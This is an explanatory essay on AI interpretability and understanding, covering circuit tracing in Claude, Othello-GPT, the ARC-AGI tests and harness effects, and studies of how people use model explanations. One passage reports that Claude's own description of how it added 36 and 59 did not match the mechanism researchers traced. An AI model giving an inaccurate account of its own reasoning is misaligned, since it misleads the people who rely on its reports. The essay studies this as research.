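| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

On the first circle, 21 scores almost as high as 13, but it scores lower on some of the others, so its total is much lower.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network's output. The network performed clearly worse when they removed any of the five frequencies, but removing everything except those five reduced its error by 70 per cent.

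They could also watch the method develop between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, while the network still performed poorly on unseen questions. Its performance jumped only afterwards, as it lost its memorised answers. For much of the training, then, testing the network on unseen questions would not have revealed the general method that was already forming.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating model trained on the same task learned to use the same trigonometry. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn quite different mechanisms for modular addition.

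### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model has to learn addition along with everything else. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The researchers used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to replace parts of the model with more readable units called features. These often correspond to something a person can name, such as "ends in 9". The researchers then traced how the features influenced one another to produce the answer.

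"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" identifies two main pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the rough size of the sum as "near 92". The other uses only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Neither pathway could produce the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features active. Claude had described a valid method, but not the one they had traced. They suggest that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learns to do sums through a separate process.

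Claude also uses the last-digit pathway outside written sums. The pathway's feature for 6 + 9 became active when Claude had to supply the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998.

### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) base graded criteria for understanding on findings like these. They assume that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects.

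Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which one thing appears. Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge's name, to descriptions of it in several languages and to pictures of it. Beyond this correlation, Beckmann and Queloz require that the feature respond most strongly only to that bridge and that it affect what the model does. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum activation and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

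They use "state-of-the-world understanding" to mean connecting concepts into facts and, at its best, keeping track of changes. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learnt the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its internal activity almost perfectly once they classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or the opponent, rather than as black or white. When they altered the model's internal record of a disc, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

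Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a procedure that generates them, as the network did with modular addition.

Studies can provide the evidence these criteria require, and a model can meet one criterion and fail another. But Searle could accept every finding and still deny that the model understands, since his man in the Chinese room might be following an excellent rule book. Beckmann and Queloz start from an account of understanding that doesn't require experience, and no experiment on a network can show that this is the right account.

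Finding a good mechanism in a model doesn't show that the model relies on it. Even Othello-GPT seemed to use its internal board less towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough by then.

### Many mechanisms for one task

Queloz and Beckmann made this difficulty the main subject of *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (September 2026). They use "polyphony" for the way many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel to produce a model's output. Sometimes several incomplete pathways combine, as when Claude adds 36 and 59, and sometimes a model has several mechanisms that could each do the whole task alone. They cite a 2026 study in which Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that was enough for a task. The searches found different sets with little overlap.

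In people, one competence is fair evidence of another. Someone who can explain long division can usually do it and spot mistakes in it, because all three tasks draw on much the same knowledge. A language model may use separate mechanisms to explain, calculate and check answers, so success at one of these tasks is much weaker evidence about the others. Queloz and Beckmann therefore object to calling GPT-4o's understanding of rhyme an illusion.

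Failure on a task is also poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge or mechanisms to do it. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues studied a network trained on Manhattan taxi routes and concluded from its mistakes that it had not learnt the street map. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague have since recovered an accurate map from inside the network. They traced the mistakes to the part that tracks the taxi's position, which became unreliable on longer routes and detours. In another study, models failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent.

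A model's success on a task can be just as misleading. Researchers trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it did so reliably, but partly by using the actors' names. Replacing a name with one that usually went with the opposite verdict often reversed its answer.

Queloz and Beckmann warn interpretability researchers not to conclude that an answer is poorly founded just because a particular good mechanism was inactive or a crude shortcut contributed. Another good mechanism may have produced the answer, and an answer that relies partly on a shortcut may still be well founded. For example, Claude's method depends on the estimate "near 92", which is crude and wrong.

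Under their revised definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from "sound circuitry". Circuitry is sound if it matches the structure of the subject non-accidentally and closely enough to give reliably correct answers when the model uses it properly. The model must also activate the circuitry in this case and apply it correctly, and the circuitry must control the output. No single mechanism has to do all this, and different mechanisms may do it on different occasions.

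The definition separates the depth of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general its circuitry is, from its hold, meaning how reliably that circuitry governs the output. The taxi network had a good map, but the map did not reliably govern its output. A claim of understanding must also state a task and a range of cases. For example, "Claude understands addition" becomes something like "sound circuitry reliably governs Claude's answers to two-digit sums", which leaves open whether Claude can explain how it adds.

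### Three positions on AI understanding

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), written before most of this evidence existed, describes researchers as almost evenly divided. In a survey that year, 51 per cent of 480 language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. Supporters pointed to what the models could do. Opponents replied that training on text teaches a model the form of language but not its meaning, so it can use the word "tickle" without having felt a tickle.

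*Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that Mitchell and Krakauer did not define understanding themselves. They asked whether it is a category error to speak of understanding in AI systems, whether these systems form concepts like ours, and whether correlations on a vast scale might amount to a new kind of understanding. They thought that answering these questions would require new methods for revealing the systems' internal mechanisms.

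Queloz and Beckmann divide people into three groups by how they treat the word "understanding". The first applies it freely to language models, the second allows only mathematical or statistical descriptions of them, and the third thinks only their outputs matter.

People who readily say that AI models understand can point out that nobody inspects a person's neurons before saying that the person understands. Human brains also do many things at once, and people are often bad at explaining what they do well. If a model can handle new questions in many forms, refusing to say that it understands looks like a double standard, and the discovery of features inside models that work much like concepts makes that refusal harder to justify.

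The case for describing language models only in statistical terms is equally good. The mathematics correctly describes everything a model computes, and people have been too ready to see minds in machines since ELIZA. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of BERT, an early language model that came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. It had relied on clues such as the word "not", and when researchers changed the test to remove them, BERT did no better than guessing. Polyphony strengthens this case, because if the usual inferences from "understands" fail for language models, it may be safest to stop using the word.

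People can judge whether a system's outputs are reliable without knowing how it produces them. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieves pain, and prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone worked out how. When people can check an answer directly, they have even less need to know where it came from. For example, a computer-verified proof is correct regardless of how the model found it.

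Queloz and Beckmann reply to the last two groups with what they call the reintroduction argument. A doctor asks a model about a puzzling case and has to decide whether to trust its diagnosis. She can't tell from its score of 95 per cent on a medical benchmark whether this is one of the cases it gets wrong. She could look at its record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which she is trying to identify. She therefore needs to know whether the model's process follows the causes of disease or only surface cues. Once she asks that, they argue, she is drawing the old distinction between understanding and parroting, even if she never uses either word.

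The argument works well against people who care only about outputs, provided the case is unusual and nobody can check the output in time. It works less well against people who prefer statistical language. A meteorologist can ask whether a forecasting program tracks the causes of storms or relies on coincidences in old records, and use the answer to decide how far to trust the program, without thinking that it understands the weather.

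Queloz and Beckmann would say that the meteorologist is using the concept of understanding under another name. But their definition keeps little of the ordinary concept. It doesn't let us infer one competence from another, and a pocket calculator comes close to satisfying it for addition. The doctor needs a notion of a reliable process suited to the subject, which someone who prefers statistical language can accept without calling it understanding. The remaining dispute is largely about which word will mislead people less, and "understands" encourages the inferences that Queloz and Beckmann warn against.

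### Who decides that a mechanism is sound

Whichever word people use, someone has to judge the mechanism. Queloz and Beckmann require a standard that doesn't depend on the model, and mathematics provides one for addition. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) set a stricter requirement in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*. They trained a small model to add whole numbers and verified its entire method, including rare cases, until it had no known way of failing.

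For some questions, researchers can judge a model's internal reasoning against established medical knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude chose visual disturbances. The researchers traced this answer through internal features representing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question had not named. This matches the diagnostic reasoning described in medical textbooks. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude's first choice became decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile system.

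The researchers were less sure how Claude reasoned about a breathless patient with swollen ankles. Claude chose to ask about chest pain, an excellent question for distinguishing two heart conditions, but the researchers couldn't tell from its internal pathways whether it had compared the two.

Other subjects have no agreed standard. One of Queloz and Beckmann's examples is a judge who receives sentencing recommendations from an AI system. Lawyers disagree about what a sentence should depend on, so they will also disagree about which mechanisms for choosing one are sound. Looking inside the model can show which factors it relies on, but not whether it should rely on them.

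Experts may also fail to recognise a good method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication use a tidy procedure, converting multiplication into addition much as logarithms do. The procedure had seemed much messier than the one networks use for addition because earlier researchers had analysed it with mathematics suited to addition. This happened in a subject where the right answers are known, so such mistakes are a more serious worry where a model may have found something new.

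### Frontier models

The clearest results come from small networks, and Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain even a single-layer one. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their method also explains one word choice at a time, whereas many newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the company's developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

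Queloz and Beckmann reply that we can judge how a model performs one kind of task without explaining the whole model. They also cite reasons to expect larger models to form general procedures more readily than small ones. Their best example from a general-purpose model is Llama-3.1-8B, in which 28 neurons in one layer handle both ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts that to February.

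This shows that a general-purpose model can form a general method, but not that a much larger one has done so for medicine or used it for a particular patient. Developers have begun to include some evidence about internal mechanisms in their reports on new models, but Queloz and Beckmann accept that people will often have only behaviour to judge by. In that case they recommend trying unfamiliar problems, rewording questions in ways that shouldn't change the answer, and changing details that should. The doctor with the puzzling case can do all of this today, but she can't yet inspect the mechanism behind the diagnosis.

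## The ARC tests of general intelligence

Researchers who can't inspect a model's internal mechanisms can still test it on problems unlike any in its training data. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, based both a definition of intelligence and a test on this idea. The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose three versions are now called ARC-AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, though researchers disagree about the details. The first version of the test remained hard for language models for five years, but the third remained hard for less than six months. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the third version in September 2026, the company's president suggested that the age of AGI had begun.

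### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A person who plays chess well is probably good at learning other things, because nobody is born knowing chess. A chess program may owe its strength to rules its programmers wrote or to millions of practice games, and may be unable to learn anything else. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, concluded that skill at a task is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence, since developers can "buy" skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In slightly simpler notation than his, the formula is

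I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)].

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers all such courses, so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets less credit. The main idea is in the fraction, which divides the difficulty of generalising (GD) by prior knowledge (P) plus experience (E).

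Chollet measured all three against the shortest program that solves the task. P is the share of that program the system already contains, in effect, before training. E is the new and relevant information the system receives during training, relative to the program's length. GD is the share someone would still have to write, starting from the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly. If this second program also works on the test, GD is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system does.

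Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with the same GD. Both have E = 0.4, but the first has P = 0.1 and the second has P = 0.6. P + E is 0.5 for the first and 1.0 for the second, so the first system scores twice as high.

Nobody can calculate I exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job. The formula is therefore a guide to designing tests rather than an operational definition. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 commentary in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. This conflicts little with Chollet's position, since he wrote that other definitions could be valid and that he wanted a useful one.

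### Working a puzzle

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three or four. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the original version, the solver had three attempts to get every cell right.

In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. The table shows an invented one-row puzzle with the same rule. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is an empty cell.

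| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | R · · · B · | · · · R B · |
| Second example | · R · B · · | · · R B · · |
| Test | B · · · R · | ? |

Red moves three cells to the right in the first example but only one in the second, and it stops in a different place each time, so the rule can't be a fixed distance or a fixed destination. "Move right until you touch blue" fits both examples, but the test has no blue cell to the right of red. The solver has to realise that red moves towards blue, which happened to be on the right in both examples. The answer is B R · · · ·. A program that only moves red to the right solves the examples but needs a small edit for the test, and GD measures the size of such edits.

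The puzzles capture part of Chollet's definition. They are meant to keep prior knowledge roughly equal among test-takers, so they avoid language and learned symbols such as arrows. Instead, they draw on ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which some developmental psychologists think people are born with. Every puzzle is different, and Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 private so that nobody could practise on them.

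But the score is the share of puzzles solved, with no term for P, E or GD. A model that has trained on millions of similar puzzles gets the same credit as a person who has never seen one. Chollet listed the lack of a generalisation measure among ARC's weaknesses. He also admitted that nobody had established the test's validity by checking whether ARC scores predict success at anything else.

### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

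The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse for years. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5 per cent in 2024.

OpenAI's o3 generates long chains of reasoning before it answers. In December 2024 it scored 75.7 per cent with six samples per puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) from ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. He thought earlier models could only fetch and apply stored patterns, while o3 seemed to search for a new combination to fit each puzzle.

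The score had some caveats. At prices ARC Prize later used for its estimates, o3 cost about $26 per puzzle in the cheaper setting and $4,560 in the more expensive one, while a person would do a puzzle for about $5. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. Chollet's original design allowed this, but ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without that training, so it could not estimate how much the training helped. Even in the more expensive setting, o3 failed about 9 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles, including some that people find easy.

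### ARC-AGI-2 and mass-produced practice

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but required more steps of reasoning, such as applying several rules in order or working out what a symbol means in the puzzle. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, puts the average person's score at 60 per cent.

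ARC Prize describes the puzzles as fully solvable by humans because at least two people solved each one. A group of people can therefore solve every puzzle between them, but a typical member would fail many.

Models caught up on ARC-AGI-2 within about a year. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent, only 11 points below its score on ARC-AGI-1. The survey warns that such gains may come mostly from training on huge numbers of artificial puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could do this. A model invents puzzles, solves them and checks the answers, and the developer then trains it on the reasoning that succeeded. Repeating this millions of times would cover so many puzzles that few of the private test puzzles would be new to the model.

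The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. ARC files represent colours as numbers, and Gemini's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. This strongly suggests that Gemini had seen ARC data, which had been public since 2019, but it is much weaker evidence that Gemini was trained on millions of imitations.

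By the end of 2026, high scores no longer required a proprietary model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on the private puzzles in that year's competition, where entries had to run offline on limited hardware. The best scored 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard using a freely available model. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another process revised their answers. Frieder attributes the score to many separate design and training choices, so it partly reflects the engineering around the model.

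### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It isn't told the controls or the goal, so it has to work out both and use what it learns on harder levels. ARC Prize switched to games partly to test exploration and planning, which a fixed puzzle hardly requires, and partly to make practising on mass-produced examples less useful. It published only 25 games, kept 110 private, and deliberately made the private ones different from the public ones.

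The scoring is also closer to Chollet's definition. If a person needs *h* actions to complete a level and the AI system needs *a*, the system's score for the level is

(h/a)²,

with a cap so that an unusually short solution can't dominate the average. A system that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and thinking doesn't count as an action. The number of actions is a reasonable proxy for the experience a player needs within a game, but the score still ignores whatever the system learned beforehand.

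Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed. This is why it says humans score 100 per cent. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent.

Such scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees and remembers and which tools it can use. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0 without a special harness and 97.1 per cent with one built by researchers at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0 with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that people had built their own understanding of some games into the harness, and decided not to use special harnesses for official scores.

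### Two scores for the same model

A harness can also help without containing hints about the games. In the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, lost its hidden reasoning after every action and scored 7.8 per cent. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI reran the test with software that kept the reasoning and summarised older parts of the conversation. ARC Prize replied that a shared setup without special settings made comparisons fair.

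When GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the visible notes that the model keeps. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by the model's developer, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives the scores at each reasoning setting.

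| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The setup mattered far more than the amount of reasoning. TNW reports in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the improvement may come from how the adapter handles the game's history. TNW also corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent although the two models had used different setups.

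The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because they all get the same interface. The adapter is arguably better for comparing a model with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The adapter also avoids most of the foundation's original objection to harnesses, because it is a general feature rather than a set of instructions for playing these games.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the human baseline, which is the median for people who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when the systems won. It now says that frontier models are about as efficient as people once the models have learned how a game works.

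Later scores also differed between setups. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 per cent, TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), but it needed the adapter. It scored 70.3 per cent on the Standard harness, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoting ARC Prize. Elsewhere, Mowshowitz reports 79 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, according to Faisal. Frieder's system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard by keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Teams built these competition systems for the test, so their scores cannot be compared directly with those of general-purpose models.

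### Whether Astra is general intelligence

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a historical claim that people may look back on Astra as the beginning of something, not a claim that anyone had measured AGI. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that the system was impressive. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, thought the key question was how robust its abilities were, and expected problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

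They disagreed partly because they were using different definitions of AGI. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company could meet OpenAI's definition by training a system separately, at enormous expense, for each kind of job. That system would not meet ARC Prize's definition, because it would learn less efficiently than a human. A system that learned as fast as a person but knew very little might meet ARC Prize's definition but not OpenAI's, since employers would have to teach it first.

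ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence of how well a model can do paid work. OpenAI's GDPval test is more relevant because it uses tasks from real occupations, but the company gave no GDPval result for Astra, according to an EconoTimes article on Astra's two scores (2026).

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), from Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover, instead of setting a single threshold. An "emerging" system does at least as well as an unskilled person, and a "competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult. The next two grades start at the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and the highest requires outperforming all humans. The paper rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI. Competent AGI would require at least median skill across most non-physical tasks, including learning new ones. Astra's result is good evidence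 that it can learn new games, but the people it outperformed were ordinary members of the public, and the games cover only a narrow range of tasks.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI systems on ten abilities drawn from research on human intelligence, each worth 10 per cent. They include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, vision, speed and long-term memory. A system with the full range of a well-educated adult would score 100 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60, with zero for storing new long-term memories. ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests on-the-spot reasoning, so even a perfect score on it would cover little more than a tenth of what the paper measures. The adapter helped Astra keep track of a game in progress, but that is not evidence that it would remember the game a week later.

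This profile lets two people see which ability they disagree about. However, weighting the abilities equally is a choice, and a total can hide a serious weakness. For example, a system that lost only 10 per cent because it could form no lasting memories would still be a poor replacement for most employees.

On the published evidence, Astra meets the efficiency part of ARC Prize's definition in one kind of game, but no one has shown that it meets any of the four definitions in full. Outsiders know little about how OpenAI trained it, so they can't tell how much practice on similar games contributed to the result.

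### Moving the goalposts

ARC Prize has twice responded to high scores by publishing a harder test. Once machines began to pass the imitation game, critics similarly doubted that it measured intelligence. The historian Pamela McCorduck observed more generally that each time somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics said that it wasn't thinking.

In 2019, Chollet answered this charge by arguing that skill at chess is a sign of intelligence in people, but not in machines that acquire that skill differently. On that view, critics who stopped accepting chess as a test of intelligence had found a flaw in the test.

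Defenders of the ARC tests usually say that passing each one was only ever a necessary condition for general intelligence. A system that can't do something most people find easy lacks part of general intelligence, but a system that passes may still lack other parts. The record mostly supports this defence. When o3 succeeded in 2024, Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI did not mean achieving AGI, and that ARC Prize had said so dozens of times that year. In January 2025, before either later version was public, ARC Prize (2025) said that future versions would aim to shrink the gap between people and AI towards zero.

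Chollet's original paper made stronger claims than this defence does. He suggested that a system with human-level performance on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, and that its scope would be close to that of human thought. He called these claims "highly speculative" and said they might prove entirely wrong. They probably were wrong about ARC-AGI-1. The version of o3 that did so well on it still failed some very easy tasks, and early tests suggested that it might score under 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format. It is reasonable to drop a failed prediction, but a pass is now taken to show less than Chollet once hoped.

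A series of necessary conditions also needs a stopping point, or no result could ever count as success. Chollet proposed one in 2024, writing that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The standard is demanding, and whether it is met depends partly on how hard and how cleverly people look for such tasks. It is still fair, because anyone can try, and a single good example is enough to show that a gap remains.

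ARC Prize may be about to stop limiting its tests to tasks that ordinary people find easy. After Astra's result, the foundation said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors. Most people find both difficult. If the next test requires them, a system could fail it without lacking any ability that most people have, and ARC Prize would find it much harder to answer the charge that it is moving the goalposts.

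## Interpretability judged by what people can do with a model

The ARC tests measure a model's abilities, but tests of interpretability often measure whether people can predict a model's output, or notice when that output is wrong, after seeing the model's workings or an explanation of one of its answers. Researchers turned to such tests partly because they couldn't agree on what "interpretable" meant.

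Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers regularly called models interpretable without defining the word. He found that it covered several properties. It could mean that a model was simple enough for a person to work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, or that each of its parts, such as the weight it gives to a patient's age, had a clear meaning. It could also mean that training was proven to always lead to the same model. Other researchers called a model interpretable if it came with explanations produced afterwards, such as a written justification or a list of similar cases. These explanations can be useful without showing how the model works. People are interpretable only in this last sense, because they can explain their decisions but nobody can follow the workings of their brains.

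A model can be interpretable in one sense but not another. Researchers often call linear models interpretable because they simply multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, but nobody can work through one with thousands of inputs. A small neural network may be easier to follow. The weights can also mislead. Lipton points out that vaccination might appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age as an input.

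People also want interpretability for different reasons, including trust, fairness and the search for causes. Lipton thought that they ask for it when a model's accuracy on test data leaves out something they care about. In one of his examples, a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients had in fact died less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat urgently, it might have withdrawn the care that was protecting them. Lipton concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense, and anyone who offers explanations should show that the explanations achieve a stated purpose.

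### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wanted to replace what they called a "you'll know it when you see it" standard. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a model in terms a person can understand, and distinguished three ways to test for it.

The most direct way to test interpretability is to have a model's intended users try it on the job it is meant for. Researchers might test whether the model's explanation helps doctors catch errors in a diagnosis, and compare it with an explanation written by another doctor. This method requires the fewest assumptions, but it is expensive, and the result may not apply to other jobs.

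Researchers can test interpretability more cheaply by giving ordinary people a simplified task. They might see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. The first task measures simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output from an explanation or description of the model. Lipton used the word more strictly, for a model that a person can work through in full. Researchers who use simplified tasks assume that these tasks keep whatever matters in the real one.

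The cheapest tests involve no people. Researchers measure a formal property, such as sparsity (how few inputs a model uses), as a proxy for interpretability. This assumes someone has already shown that people do better with sparser models.

Doshi-Velez and Kim regarded the links between the three as an open problem. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, where each cell records how well the method worked on the task. Researchers could then look for patterns that predict which method suits a new task. They acknowledged that filling in the table would be expensive because every cell requires an experiment in a real setting.

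### Predicting, following and correcting a price model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested two features that people often assume make a model interpretable: few inputs and visible workings. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

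In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. One group saw only these facts. The other four groups also saw the price predicted by a linear model, which used either two of the facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or all eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. The researchers made the two models as similar as they could and chose ordinary apartments for which both gave the same rounded price, so that only the presentation differed.

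After practising on ten apartments, each person judged twelve new ones. They guessed what price the model would give, saw the model's price, then made their own estimate. If *m* is the model's price, *g* the person's guess of it and *e* the person's own estimate, then

error in predicting the model = |m − g|, and

departure from the model = |m − e|.

People predicted the model's output best when they saw the weights of the two-input version, which were $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger version did worse than everyone else, including people who saw no weights.

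Being able to predict the model didn't make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than its users, so copying its price would have improved their estimates on average. Yet the estimates of people with the simple, visible model differed from its price about as much as those of people with the complex, hidden one. People with the simple model said they were slightly more confident in it, but this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

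The experiment ended with two apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms, to test whether people would notice large errors by the model. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the simple model's price. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the weights didn't stay significantly closer to the model's price for this apartment, but they estimated its true price less accurately. People with no model did better on this apartment than people who had one.

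These results held up in a second experiment, in which 750 people judged the same apartments at a tenth of the price. The researchers suspected that seeing the model's weights distracted people from the apartment itself. They also noticed that people who couldn't see the weights wrongly expected the model to allow for the odd layout, and so guessed that it would predict a lower price than it did. That guess was still on the screen when they made their own estimate, so being bad at predicting the model may have helped them resist its mistake.

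The last two experiments tested these explanations. In the third, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they saw any model, and those who later saw the weights no longer did worse on the unusual ones. Participants' estimates also moved no further towards the simple, visible model than towards the complex, hidden one. In the fourth, 800 people gave only their own estimates, so no guess about the model could influence them. People who saw the weights again did worse, but the difference was not significant when a message warned them about the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. This supports the idea that the weights distracted people, although in practice someone would have to know which cases need a warning.

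Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in effect treat interpretability as a construct, a quality that can only be measured indirectly. Campbell and Fiske required different measures of the same construct to agree, but the study's three measures did not. People who became better at predicting the model's output did not follow the model more closely, and they became worse at correcting its mistakes. This fits Lipton's view that the word "interpretability" covers several things.

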